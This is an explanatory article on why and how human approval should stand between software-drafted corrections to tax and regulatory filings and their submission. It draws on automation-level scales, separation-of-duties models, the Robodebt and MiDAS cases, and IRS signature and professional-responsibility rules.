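# Human approval between automated proposal and submission of tax and regulatory filings

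## What is an approval gate on a filing, and what does it separate?

Tax authorities, environmental agencies, securities regulators and customs services depend on people and firms to send them documents about their own affairs. A filing is any such document that the law requires, such as a tax return, an emissions report or a customs declaration. The filer is the person or firm legally required to file. Many filers use a preparer, a professional who prepares or submits the filing for them.

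An approval gate is a point at which a filing cannot be submitted until an authorised person has explicitly approved it. It separates preparing the filing, when anyone can still discard the work, from submitting it, which has legal consequences. Software has long done the arithmetic on tax and regulatory filings and checked them for empty fields. In 2026 several companies sell software that also reads the source documents, fills in the return, looks for errors and drafts the changes. Submission would be easy to automate too, since it is usually electronic.

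An approval gate holds proposals, which are corrections that software has drafted and that have no legal effect until someone submits them. A correction is a change to a draft filing or an amendment to one already submitted. Submission means sending a filing to the authority so that it takes legal effect. The approver is the person whose decision allows a proposal to be submitted. Filer, preparer and approver are roles, and one person can hold several. Someone who does her own taxes is both filer and approver and has no preparer. When a company files, the company is the filer and one of its officers may be the approver.

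An approval gate stops the software from submitting a filing until a person explicitly approves it. A banner that asks the user to check the return while the software carries on is only a reminder. Silence does not count as approval, and neither does opening the file.

### A running example

A US taxpayer files as single and pays 22% on the top slice of her income. After she files her return for the year, software compares it with her bank records and finds $640 of savings interest that she did not report and $2,000 of student loan interest that she did not deduct. It drafts an amended return with both changes.

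The arithmetic is short. The unreported interest adds 22% of $640, or $140.80, to her tax. The deduction takes off 22% of $2,000, or $440. Together the changes give her a refund of $299.20, about $299. (The example assumes that she stays in the 22% bracket throughout and that her income is low enough for the full deduction. It leaves out state tax, and any interest or penalty for paying late.)

The evidence for one change is much stronger than for the other. The savings account is in her name and the bank statement gives the amount, so there is little to dispute. The deduction depends on whether she has a legal duty to repay the loan. If her father signed the loan contract and she makes the payments to help him, she cannot take the deduction. Her bank records would still show the same $2,000 going to the same lender as if she had signed the contract herself. The software has no access to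 the contract, so she has to tell it whether she is legally required to repay the loan.

If the loan is her father's, the correct amendment includes only the interest, and she owes about $141. If the proposal were filed as drafted, she would receive $299 she is not owed and still owe the $141, an error of $440. She could also approve the deduction and drop the interest, for a refund of $440, but that would omit income she now knows about. The net figure of $299 combines a well-supported change with one that depends on a fact nobody has yet checked.

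### From discrepancy to acceptance

A filing passes through six stages, and software can take part in nearly all of them.

| Stage | In the example | Can software do it? | Legal effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect a discrepancy | The bank statement shows $640 that the return lacks | Yes | None |
| Draft a correction | An amended return with both changes | Yes | None |
| Review | Someone compares the draft with the bank statement and the loan contract | In part: it can reconcile figures and flag doubtful items | None |
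| Approve and attest | The taxpayer decides and signs | No, this is the approver's act | She takes responsibility for what the filing states |
| Submit | The amended return goes to the tax authority | Yes, once the approver has approved | Begins here |
| Receive acceptance or rejection | The authority's computers check the filing and reply | Yes, it can receive and report the reply | A rejected filing goes back for repair |

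Review means checking whether the draft is correct. Approval is the decision to let it go forward, which requires authority as well as knowledge. People easily confuse the two because one person often does both in a single sitting. But a junior accountant can review a return that she has no power to approve, and a busy partner can approve one he has barely reviewed. If the gate records only the partner's click, the record will not show whether he reviewed the return properly.

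Approval comes with an attestation, a signed statement that the filing is true and complete, often made under penalty of perjury. Its legal force is the main reason the fourth stage belongs to a person. A program could fill in the signature field, but that would not give a particular person grounds to believe the contents, which is what the signature asserts.

Until a filing is submitted, anyone can delete the draft without changing the taxpayer's legal position. After submission, correcting a mistake requires another filing. The authority's computers automatically check things such as format and identity before accepting a filing. These checks do not establish who signed a loan contract, so acceptance should not reassure anyone about the loan, and the authority can still ask about it later.

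### Suggesting, acting on consent, acting unless vetoed

Engineers who study how people work with machines describe these divisions of labour with a standard ten-level scale. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set it out in 2000, based on work by Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, and Shneiderman (2020) reproduces it in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. At level 7 it acts first and always informs the human afterwards. At level 8 it informs the human only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts and ignores the human altogether.

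The important levels for filings are 4, 5 and 6. Level 4 software would draft the amended return, and the taxpayer would have to send it herself. Level 5 software would send the return once she approved the draft. Level 6 software would notify her that the return will go out on Friday unless she objects. If she were travelling and missed the message, a deduction claim that nobody had checked would reach the tax authority in her name.

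An approval gate is compatible with levels 4 and 5 but not with level 6, because a level 6 system sends the proposal if the human does nothing, while a level 5 system leaves it unsent. A time limit alone does not place a system at level 6, since the system can still require a click. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), a survey of data-analysis systems in which people and software share the initiative, describes one design that proposes an action, gives the user some time to accept or decline, and performs the action when the user clicks to accept. The survey sorted its systems by the same ten levels, found only five of those levels in use, and noted that researchers had explored the higher ones less.

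A single number for a whole product can mislead, though. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided automation into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), and the level can differ between stages. Tax software might collect bank records and compare them with the return without asking anyone (level 7 or above), suggest one correction (level 4), and transmit it only on approval (level 5). Calling such a product "autonomous" is therefore useful only if one specifies the stage.

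*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard for the equipment its staff use, advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred alternative, which is level 4. Read strictly, this advice would stop software from transmitting even a return that a person had approved. That seems too strict for filings, because sending the return involves little uncertainty once the taxpayer has decided about the loan, and the FAA accepts high levels of automation for tasks of that sort. The advice fits the decision about the deduction well, because that is the uncertain step.

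Shneiderman objects to the whole scale because its single line from human control to computer control implies that more automation always reduces human control. He argues that a well-designed system can provide a lot of both. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected. Shneiderman's objection has force for tax work, since software that finds the $640 and puts the bank statement next to the draft leaves the taxpayer better placed to decide than she was with a shoebox of papers. But someone still has to choose between levels 5 and 6 by settling what the system does when she has not answered. Shneiderman also notes that medical, legal and financial applications may allow time to reflect or consult a colleague, whereas an airbag leaves no time for human intervention. An amended return usually allows that time, even if the taxpayer needs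 an evening to find the loan contract.

### What companies sold in 2026

The accounts below come from the companies, either directly or through the trade press, and the time savings are the companies' own figures. Most of the products prepare original returns rather than amendments, but the order of work is the same.

TaxGPT announced its Tax Prep Agent in March 2026. According to TaxGPT (2026), the agent collects wage statements and other papers, opens the accountant's tax software in a web browser, enters the data, runs the software's built-in checks and flags whatever needs human judgment. A second program, called Agent Andrew, then compares the finished return with the source documents and lists items for a certified public accountant (CPA) to sign off. The company projects that this will save 45 minutes on each individual return and increase review capacity fivefold for a firm of 20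 people. In Accounting Today's *TaxGPT AI agent aims to complete the whole tax return*, chief executive Kashif Ali said that the accountant must resolve the flagged items and personally submit the return.

On the ten-level scale, that puts TaxGPT at level 4 for submission and much higher for data entry. An agent that works the same screens as the accountant can presumably reach the button that files the return. Ali describes who is supposed to press it, but not what would stop the agent from doing so. Without such a block, the arrangement is a working practice rather than a gate in the strict sense.

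Thomson Reuters sells a more integrated version under the name Ready to Review. The company's *AI-native tax preparation* describes one agent that extracts data from the documents and another that runs the calculations and clears the resulting warnings, so a human first sees the return at review. After review, the firm can file electronically from the same platform. Full automation covers only simple returns, and the reviewer can open a view of how each agent reasoned. Because the software resolves its own warnings, the draft is cleaner, and a reviewer who skips that view has fewer signs of where the doubtful points were.

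Later launches follow the same pattern. On 5 October 2026, Wolters Kluwer added agents to TaxWise, its software for tax preparers. The agents sort the client's documents, fill in the fields and produce a draft, and the company states that preparers approve every return before filing. *CCH Axcess Adds Agentic AI for Tax Preparation* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that a similar feature arrived in CCH Axcess later that month, with the draft again presented as a starting point for review. Intuit's product for accountants, ProConnect Tax, fills in the return from uploaded documents and shows each document beside the place where its data was entered. Stratton (2026), a marketing manager at Intuit, writes "Nothing files itself" in *IRS AI oversight is now official*.

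Magnetic places two human checks in sequence. According to Accounting Today's *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee*, its software agent drafts the return, and then one of the company's own reviewers corrects it. The reviewer is a CPA or an enrolled agent (a tax practitioner licensed by the US Internal Revenue Service). The client firm then receives the finished file with a list of open questions, spends 20 to 30 minutes on a high-level review and sends the return on. Accurate data entry alone does not make a return correct. In Magnetic's example, software copies a mortgage-interest figure perfectly into the schedule for itemised deductions, but the return is wrong because part of the interest belonged to a home office.

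Consumer software is closest to the running example because the filer is often her own approver. Intuit says that the agents in its TurboTax line for tax year 2026 look for further deductions and resolve potential errors. It also says that filers who used the deduction finder claimed $173 more in the credits and deductions it covers. A conventional calculation engine computes the tax, so the 22% in the example would be correct, but the engine does not verify who signed the loan contract.

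Intuit also plans to let certain customers, later in the filing season, prepare a return with the AI and then have a TurboTax expert review, sign and file it. The expert would take full accountability for its accuracy. This keeps the approval gate, but the person approving the return is now an expert who doesn't know the taxpayer's affairs and will have to ask her whose name is on the loan.

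## Why separate proposing a correction from submitting it?

The expert in Intuit's plan can take responsibility for a return, but the taxpayer knows who signed the student loan, and she may not realise that the deduction depends on it. The main purpose of an approval gate is to ensure that whoever takes responsibility for a filing has the relevant facts before it takes legal effect. Approval also matters because errors can be hard to undo, one error can affect many filings, and under an old accounting rule nobody should be able to complete a sensitive transaction alone.

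### Responsibility and knowledge

An attestation is useful to an authority because the authority can hold the person who signed it responsible if it is false. It can fine her, question her about what she knew and, in a serious case, prosecute her. A preparer can also lose her licence. Software has no money or licence to lose. If a program attested to the $2,000 deduction and the deduction was false, the authority would still have to find a person or company to hold responsible, and the vendor, the accounting firm and the taxpayer could each blame the others.

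Responsibility can be settled with less work than reviewing each filing, though. A vendor could guarantee every return and pay any penalties. A company officer could sign one authorization in January for the whole year's filings and review none of them. In either case, the tax authority or regulator would have someone to pursue. The need for responsibility therefore explains why a named person should answer for each filing, but not why that person has to review it.

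The taxpayer has to review the proposed correction because she often has facts that the software lacks. Many tax questions depend on facts such as whose name is on a loan contract, whether a transfer from a parent was a gift or a wage, whether a spare room served only as an office, or where a child slept for most of the year. These facts are hard to establish from bank records. Better access to documents will help, and software could probably read the names on the contract if she uploaded it. But she would first have to know that the contract mattered, or the software would have to prompt her for it.

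The taxpayer's knowledge also has limits. If the screen asks whether the deduction is correct, she may well say yes because she does make the payments. She can, however, say whether she signed the contract. When the authority already has every relevant fact and the correction is plain arithmetic, she has nothing to add, which is one reason the law lets machines make some corrections by themselves.

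### What an error costs and how far it spreads

Rejecting a bad draft takes a few minutes. But if the taxpayer submits the amendment with the false deduction, she will have to file another one and pay the $440 difference, probably with interest. She may also have to answer letters about it.

This difference in cost gives a rough test of when a gate is worth having. Suppose a proposal is wrong with probability *p*, the reviewer catches a wrong one with probability *q*, and undoing a submitted error costs *C*. Review then saves *p* × *q* × *C* per proposal on average. The gate is worth having if this saving exceeds the cost of the review plus any losses from delay and from reviewers rejecting valid corrections. As an invented example, suppose a review costs $10 of someone's time and a submitted error costs $250 to undo. Ignoring delay and mistaken rejections, the gate breaks even when *p* ×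 *q* is 4%. This happens if one proposal in twenty is wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones, or if one in ten is wrong and the reviewer catches 40%. Estimating *p* and *q* requires evidence about real software and real reviewers.

Holding back a draft also has a drawback, because the taxpayer's original return is already wrong by $640 of income and stays wrong until the amendment is submitted.

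The calculation above treats each filing separately, which understates the risk from software. Tax Adviser's *AI in tax administration* (2025) points out that tax authorities deploy systems at such scale that one error can affect a large number of taxpayers before anyone detects it. The same is true of a vendor with many customers. Suppose human preparers complete 10,000 returns, each with an independent 1% chance of containing a particular mistake. About 100 returns will be wrong, and the number will almost always fall between 70 and 130. If one program completes all 10,000 instead, and there is a 1% chance that its code contains the mistake, the expected number of wrong returns is still 100, but the actual number is either 0 or 10,000.

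Even careless approvers can be a good defence against a fault that is repeated across many taxpayers' returns. If each approver has only a one in ten chance of spotting it, the chance that the first 50 all miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. This assumes that the approvers judge independently, which they won't if the same screen misleads them all. One taxpayer's rejection also protects the others only if somebody at the vendor hears about it and can stop their returns.

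### Separation of duties, Clark-Wilson and maker-checker

Separation of duties is the rule that no single person or system may both start and complete a sensitive transaction. Accountants used it long before computers. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, built it into a formal model of computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military systems of the time focused on secrecy. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worried more about integrity, meaning that nobody, not even an authorised user, should be able to corrupt records or steal assets.

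The paper's example is a purchase in which one employee authorises the order, another records the delivery, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorises payment. If one person could do all of this, he could order goods from a company that does not exist and pay the bill, and the books would still balance. A program that checks only the books cannot find the fraud, because the mismatch is between the books and the warehouse. Separate employees can find it, as long as they don't conspire.

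The student loan deduction has the same problem. The amended return adds up and the payments match the bank statement, but the deduction conflicts with a contract outside the system.

The model has a vocabulary of its own, which carries over to filings fairly directly.

| Clark-Wilson term | Meaning | In a filing system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unconstrained data item | Input that nobody has yet checked | Bank records, scanned forms, the software's proposal |
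| Constrained data item | Data that the system protects | The filing package, the exact data and attachments that will go to the authority |
| Transformation procedure | A certified program, the only means of changing protected data | The procedures that finalise and submit the filing package |
| Integrity verification procedure | A check that the protected data are in a valid state | Reconciling the return's totals with its schedules |
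| Access triple | A user, a procedure and the data on which that user may run it | The taxpayer may submit her own return; the drafting software may submit nothing |

Under these rules, the system keeps the list of access triples and blocks anything that is not on it. Someone certifies that the list respects separation of duties. The system authenticates each user, and every procedure writes to a log that nobody can erase. A procedure that takes in unchecked data must turn it into valid data or reject it. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it, so a programmer can't approve his own code and then use it on live accounts.

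Banks use a simpler version called maker-checker, in which one employee, the maker, enters a payment and another, the checker, releases it. The bank's system blocks the release if the same user attempts both steps. In the stricter form, makers cannot release any payments. The dynamic form suits a small accounting firm better because it lets two colleagues check each other's payments but not their own.

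Nash and Poland, of the British company Gamma Secure Systems, show that practice can depart from the theory without harm. They describe a dynamic policy from real commerce that could not be implemented using the US government's criteria for trusted computers alone. They also describe a widely used product for protecting financial transactions whose policy broke Clark and Wilson's rules, even though it was sensible and separated duties. The model works better as an explanation of why duties are separated than as a checklist that every filing system must pass.

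Separation also works better for some filers than others. In a company, it prevents an employee who puts his own bank account into a draft refund claim from submitting the claim himself. It does not stop a taxpayer who prepares her own return from claiming a deduction she knows is false, since she is the only human involved. Adding a second program, as TaxGPT does, only partly substitutes for a second person. It may catch a wrongly copied figure, but neither program has the loan contract. If the drafting agent works under the approver's login, the system cannot tell the drafter from the approver.

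### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government recovered supposed overpayments of social security benefits through an automated scheme known as Robodebt. The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) summarises how it worked. The Department of Human Services took a person's income figure from tax office data, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what she had reported for each fortnight. If the figures differed, she had to explain why. If she did not do so adequately, the department recorded a debt and could then deduct money from her future benefits, seize her tax refund or recover money from her bank account.

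Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income for the 13 fortnights she spends on benefits. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$500 each, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. Although the annual total is correct, the average is wrong for every fortnight, and entitlement under Australian law depended on actual fortnightly income.

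*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces the overview of the Royal Commission's July 2023 report on Robodebt. Data matching predated the scheme. In earlier years, compliance officers reviewed the 20,000 or so most suspicious files a year, contacted each person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give details. Under Robodebt, the department moved the work online and aimed to remove its own staff from most cases. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notifications a week and deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters.

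This was level 6 on the ten-level scale, because the correction went through unless the person who stood to lose from it vetoed it. Pilots in 2015 had already shown that only about 40% of recipients made contact, and many of the letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer opened. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaged income to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system. A filer's knowledge is a good safeguard only if she is asked while she still has it, but those who did respond had to account for earnings up to five years old, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

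According to Beach, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the commission named removing the human element as a key factor in the harm.

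That finding supports human review, but having an officer click to approve each debt would not have been enough. The department ran a manual version in 2015, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax office data when the recipient did not respond. An officer with those instructions would have approved the same unlawful debts. The useful part of the old procedure was that staff phoned the recipient or wrote to the employer. The error also continued after people had noticed it. In-house lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, newspapers were reporting many wrong debts by January 2017, and tribunal members set aside debts for lack of evidence, but the department corrected only the individual cases and kept averaging.

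The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) makes 57 recommendations. Those on automated decisions call for a clear route to review, plain explanations, publication of the business rules and a body with power to audit the systems, but not for a human to approve every decision.

Undoing the scheme has taken longer than running it. The government promised refunds and cancelled the debts, and in June 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement of A$112 million. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. New evidence from the Royal Commission reopened the case. On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, comprising A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration.

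The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so administration alone could cost A$480 per claimant. People who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 for payment, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Amending a tax return is a much smaller job. These sums include claims for severe personal harm, and no tax software vendor has the power to seize a customer's refund.

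### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and automated findings of fraud with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which began deciding cases in October 2013. A federal appeals court described the procedure in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). When the system flagged a discrepancy, such as unreported income, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not answer within ten days, it recorded a finding of fraud. An unanswered questionnaire is very poor evidence of the intent that fraud requires.

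Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the state later admitted that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions, and that it had automatically added large fines. The system also looked back six years, so some of the claims dated from 2007.

The usually quoted error rate is 93%, but sources apply it to different groups of cases. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) applies it to an initial review of more than 50,000 potential fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* applies it only to findings that no human had reviewed, and reports that the state had by then confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 findings were false. The narrower reading is more plausible, because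 93% of 50,000 findings would be 46,500, whereas the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. Either way, the system was wrong far too often. But the 93% figure alone does not show how much human review would have helped, because that requires a comparable error rate for the cases that people did review.

The state settled a lawsuit by the United Auto Workers union and others in February 2017. Another, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015. The plaintiffs complained that the agency had seized wages, tax refunds and other assets without due process (Michigan Attorney General, 2022). In the summer of 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they were entitled to compensation, and that October the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval 15 months later. Not everyone the system had wrongly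 accused was eligible for a payment (Michigan Public, 2022).

### From authorities' corrections to taxpayers' filings

In Australia and Michigan, government agencies imposed corrections on people who had little power to resist. Tax software works for the filer, who chose it and can ignore it, and its mistakes may favour her, as the $299 refund would. An authority may also catch a false claim after submission, while a benefit recipient with a false debt had to challenge it herself. Neither the Australian nor the Michigan case shows how often modern tax software errs. Robodebt used a crude fixed rule, and *AI in tax administration* points out that it did not technically involve AI.

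Robodebt and the software in the running example do get from data to error in the same way. Robodebt started with an employer's total, which was often accurate, and assumed when the person had earned it. The software starts with accurate loan payments and assumes who owes the debt. In both cases the person concerned has the missing fact, and a system that proceeds without her answer proceeds without that fact. This is a good reason to make submission wait for her answer, but a weaker reason to require approval when no such fact is missing.

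### The IRS pilot

A pilot project at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which the press reported in November 2026, divides the work differently. According to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, the agency already uses machine learning to find anomalies in tax returns and compares those returns with other data for signs of identity theft or fraud. In the pilot, an AI agent would then organise the correspondence, read and summarise what the taxpayer sends in, and build a case for an employee to decide. Jim Clifford, the official in charge of return integrity, said that a human would always make the judgments, but he gave no date for deployment.

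In Michigan a flag could become a finding of fraud without anyone reading the file. Under the IRS plan a person has to decide, so an unanswered letter alone would not be enough. But the employee may see the case mainly through the agent's summary. If a taxpayer sends 40 pages and the summary omits the one that clears her, even a careful employee will decide on the wrong facts. Much depends on whether employees read the original documents, and whether they spend the time the agent saves on harder cases or on meeting a higher quota. So far the public has only an official's description of the plan, with no results.

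### Objections to the gate

Deadlines are the most practical problem with requiring approval. Missing one often guarantees a penalty, even though the draft awaiting approval may contain no error. If approval is mandatory and the approver is in hospital on the due date, no return goes out.

Splitting the proposal can reduce delay. The taxpayer can approve the $640 of interest now and leave the deduction for a later amendment, once she has found the contract. A firm can start earlier, name a deputy approver, or apply for an extension where the authority grants one. All of these keep the rule that silence is not consent, but they don't eliminate delay. For a filing due within hours, waiting could do more harm than review would prevent. An organisation with such filings needs approvers on call, or a good reason to skip approval for that class of filing.

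A carefully designed system may also make fewer mistakes than a tired person. *AI in tax administration* responds to a version of this argument, that AI needs no extra safeguards because humans err too, by noting that an automated system may make more decisions in a few years than a human officer makes in a career. This is a good point about the size of the risk, but it doesn't establish that adding a human reviewer reduces it, and a reviewer could make matters worse. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and a reviewer catches half of those but mistakenly rejects 2% of the good ones. The review prevents 5 errors but blocks about 20 valid corrections.

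Whether that is a bad trade depends on how hard each mistake is to fix. A blocked correction can often be reconsidered, but a submitted error needs a new filing. The objection may well be right for copying and arithmetic, which software does well and people find boring. It is much weaker for a question like who signed the loan. So the review should concentrate on facts that only the filer can supply and leave the arithmetic to the software.

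People may also notice a problem and not object. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* observes that many people recognised Robodebt's flaws but did not challenge its output, and suggests that a dislike of uncertainty was one cause. That explanation is speculative, but the behaviour is a problem for any approval step that relies on someone speaking up.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, after which public accounts put much of the blame on the operators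 and pilots.

Tax work could easily produce the same result. An accountant might approve 80 returns in an evening, with a few minutes for each, after an agent has already cleared the warnings. If one return is wrong, the firm has her signature and the vendor has a contract that calls her the responsible professional. The approval step would put the blame for errors on her but catch almost none of them.

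This objection is serious, and requiring a signature does not answer it. The approver needs the source documents, enough time to read them, and the freedom to refuse without penalty. The vendor should remain liable for faults she could not reasonably have seen. Removing her would still be unfair, because the loss would then fall on people with even less control. Under Robodebt, no one approved individual debts, and recipients had to prove the computer wrong or pay.

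Even good working conditions for approvers don't remove every cause of error. Terry Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that the reforms since the scandal protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural sources of the risk. Carney is a former tribunal member whose earlier article helped prompt the Australian government to seek outside legal advice on averaging in 2018. The expected savings from Robodebt depended on keeping staff out of the process, and a commercial firm can have a similar motive. An accountant can refuse a bad return, but she may have only five minutes to read it because of a fee she cannot set.

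## What do tax rules require before a return is submitted?

An accountant must sign a return however little time she has to review it. In the United States, the IRS also requires the taxpayer to sign an electronic individual return before the accounting firm sends it. Tax rules in the United States, the UK and Australia are much stricter about whether the right person approved a return than about how carefully that person read it.

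### The US signature, step by step

The IRS sets the procedure in Publication 1345, its handbook for firms that file individual returns electronically, and announced the current edition in *QuickAlerts January 2026*. If the taxpayer in the running example asks an accounting firm to file her amended return, she signs Form 8879, which authorises the firm to file electronically for her. *Form 8879* (2021) already covered amended returns as well as original ones. The steps below follow Publication 1345 and the IRS's draft of the form for December 2026.

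1. The firm finishes the return and copies five totals onto Form 8879: adjusted gross income (AGI), total tax, tax withheld, the refund and the amount owed. AGI is income after certain deductions, including the one for student loan interest.
2. The firm gives her the return and the form. She has to verify that the return is accurate, including any bank details for a refund.
3. She declares under penalty of perjury that she has examined a copy of the return and that it is "true, correct, and complete". She also chooses whether she or the firm will enter a five-digit personal identification number (PIN), which serves as her signature on the return itself.
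4. She signs and dates the form, by hand or electronically, and sends it back.
5. The firm adds its own PIN. Its preparers thereby declare, also under penalty of perjury, that they reviewed the return and that it is true, correct and complete.
6. The firm transmits the return. It keeps the signed form for three years from the return's due date or the date the IRS received it, whichever is later, and sends the form to the IRS only on request.

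If the firm's software takes electronic signatures on Form 8879, its developer must make the software block transmission until the taxpayer has signed. This is a strict approval gate because it works even if the accountant forgets about the signature. Silence does not count as approval under these rules, although some authorities treat it as acceptance of a return. The evidence that the taxpayer agreed is the signature on the form rather than the PIN, since the software may generate the PIN and the firm may enter it before the taxpayer signs.

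The IRS specifies how to prove who signed. When a taxpayer signs remotely, the software must record an image of the signed form, the date and time, the taxpayer's IP address and username, the result of an identity check, and the method of signing. If the taxpayer fails the identity questions three times, the firm must get a handwritten signature. It must be impossible to alter the signed record.

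No comparable rule requires proof that she read the return. Form 8879 would show her a refund of $299 and four other totals, but it would not mention a student loan. If she signed based on those totals alone, her declaration that she had examined the return would be false, but the firm's records would look complete.

She must also raise any doubts before signing. Once the firm has everything it needs, it must send the return as soon as possible. The IRS prohibits waiting more than three calendar days, which it calls "stockpiling".

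Taxpayers can skip Form 8879 if they enter their own PIN and prove their identity with last year's adjusted gross income or PIN. They still make the perjury declaration, and the IRS expects them to enter the PIN after reviewing the completed return. A taxpayer who hands the firm a return she has already completed may sign Form 8879 without reviewing the electronic version. The firm can rely on that signature only if the electronic version matches her paper return.

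### Changes after signing

A taxpayer does not need to sign a return again after a small correction. The IRS requires a new declaration if, after the taxpayer signs, total income or adjusted gross income changes by more than $50, or if total tax, tax withheld, the refund or the amount owed changes by more than $14. The limits apply to individual income tax returns, which the IRS defines as the 1040 family of forms, and it makes no exception for amendments.

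Suppose the bank sends a corrected form showing $60 more interest after she has signed. At 22%, her tax rises by $13.20 and her refund falls from $299.20 to $286. Both changes are within the $14 limit. But her income has risen by $60, which is over the $50 limit, and the firm needs a new signature if even one limit is exceeded.

Extra income reaches the $50 income limit before the $14 tax limit for anyone taxed at less than 28%, because $14 is 28% of $50. Above that rate, it reaches the tax limit first. Other changes have different effects, as the table shows for the same taxpayer.

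| Change after signing | Change in total income or AGI | Change in tax, withholding, refund or amount owed | New signature? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A corrected bank form adds $40 of interest | $40 | $8.80 | No |
| A corrected bank form adds $60 of interest | $60 | $13.20 | Yes |
| The firm corrects tax withheld from $1,000 to $1,020 | None | $20 | Yes |
| The software removes the $2,000 loan deduction | $2,000 | $440 | Yes |
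| The software relabels $640 of interest as other income taxed at the same rate | None | None | No |

The limits work well for the loan deduction, because nobody can add or remove it after she signs without asking her again. They don't cover changes that leave the totals the same. If the software relabelled the interest, the firm would have to give her a copy of what it sent, but would not need her to sign it.

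The rule for bank details is stricter. The firm must never change the direct deposit information after the taxpayer has signed, even though a new account number doesn't affect any totals on the return. This matters only for original returns because the IRS does not yet pay refunds on amended returns by direct deposit.

The $50 and $14 limits also apply when the IRS rejects a return and the firm corrects and resends it. The firm has to compare the new figures with the original electronic return, so three separate additions of $20 count as $60. An agent that repairs rejected returns by itself would have to compare each new version with that original. The firm must also give the taxpayer a copy of the new version.

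### Circular 230 and the IRS alert on AI

Circular 230 is the binding set of Treasury regulations for people who practise before the IRS. The IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) can discipline those who break them. Circular 230 does not cover everyone who works on returns. The IRS's *Drawing the Line* explains that it applies to "practitioners", who represent taxpayers before the agency or otherwise practise before it, and not to people with more limited roles in tax services.

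Section 10.22 requires due diligence in "preparing or assisting in the preparation of, approving, and filing tax returns", so it covers an accountant who only approves what software has drafted. Section 10.35 requires competence, and section 10.36 makes the people who run a firm's tax practice responsible for adequate procedures.

OPR explained how these duties apply to AI in Alert 2026-19, issued on 24 June 2026. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* reports that OPR holds practitioners fully responsible for work they produce with AI. They must treat AI output as a starting point and verify the facts, citations and calculations. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* quotes a further instruction to "thoroughly review all AI-created documents" before they go to a client or the IRS.

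The alert created no new rules. The Syracuse Law Review's *Can Your Tax Advisor Use AI?* describes it as applying existing ethical standards. Stromsem (2026), in *OPR Guidance on Use of AI in Tax Practice*, calls it "broad and general", partly because the technology is still changing.

The duty to verify facts is general, but it applies to some extent in the running example. Recalculating 22% of $2,000 verifies the calculation but not whether the taxpayer has to repay the loan. That is a fact, which the accountant can verify only by reading the contract or asking the taxpayer.

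OPR also expects firms to train staff, monitor accuracy, vet outside AI tools and document all of this. Current Federal Tax Developments explains that, under section 10.36, OPR can discipline a firm's leaders if they fail to take reasonable steps through wilfulness, recklessness or gross incompetence. That includes failing to act on a pattern of violations that they know or should know about. An accountant with 80 returns to approve in an evening may therefore not take all the blame. A partner who knows that nobody at the firm has time to check the drafts has a duty to act, although the threshold for disciplining the partner is high.

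OPR warned practitioners not to bill for hours that AI saved them and told them to credit cost reductions to the client. A firm can still charge for the time it spends checking. But if a vendor advertises 45 minutes saved on each return, clients may expect the whole saving, and the firm will have to explain why it spent some of that time on review.

### HMRC's expectations of developers

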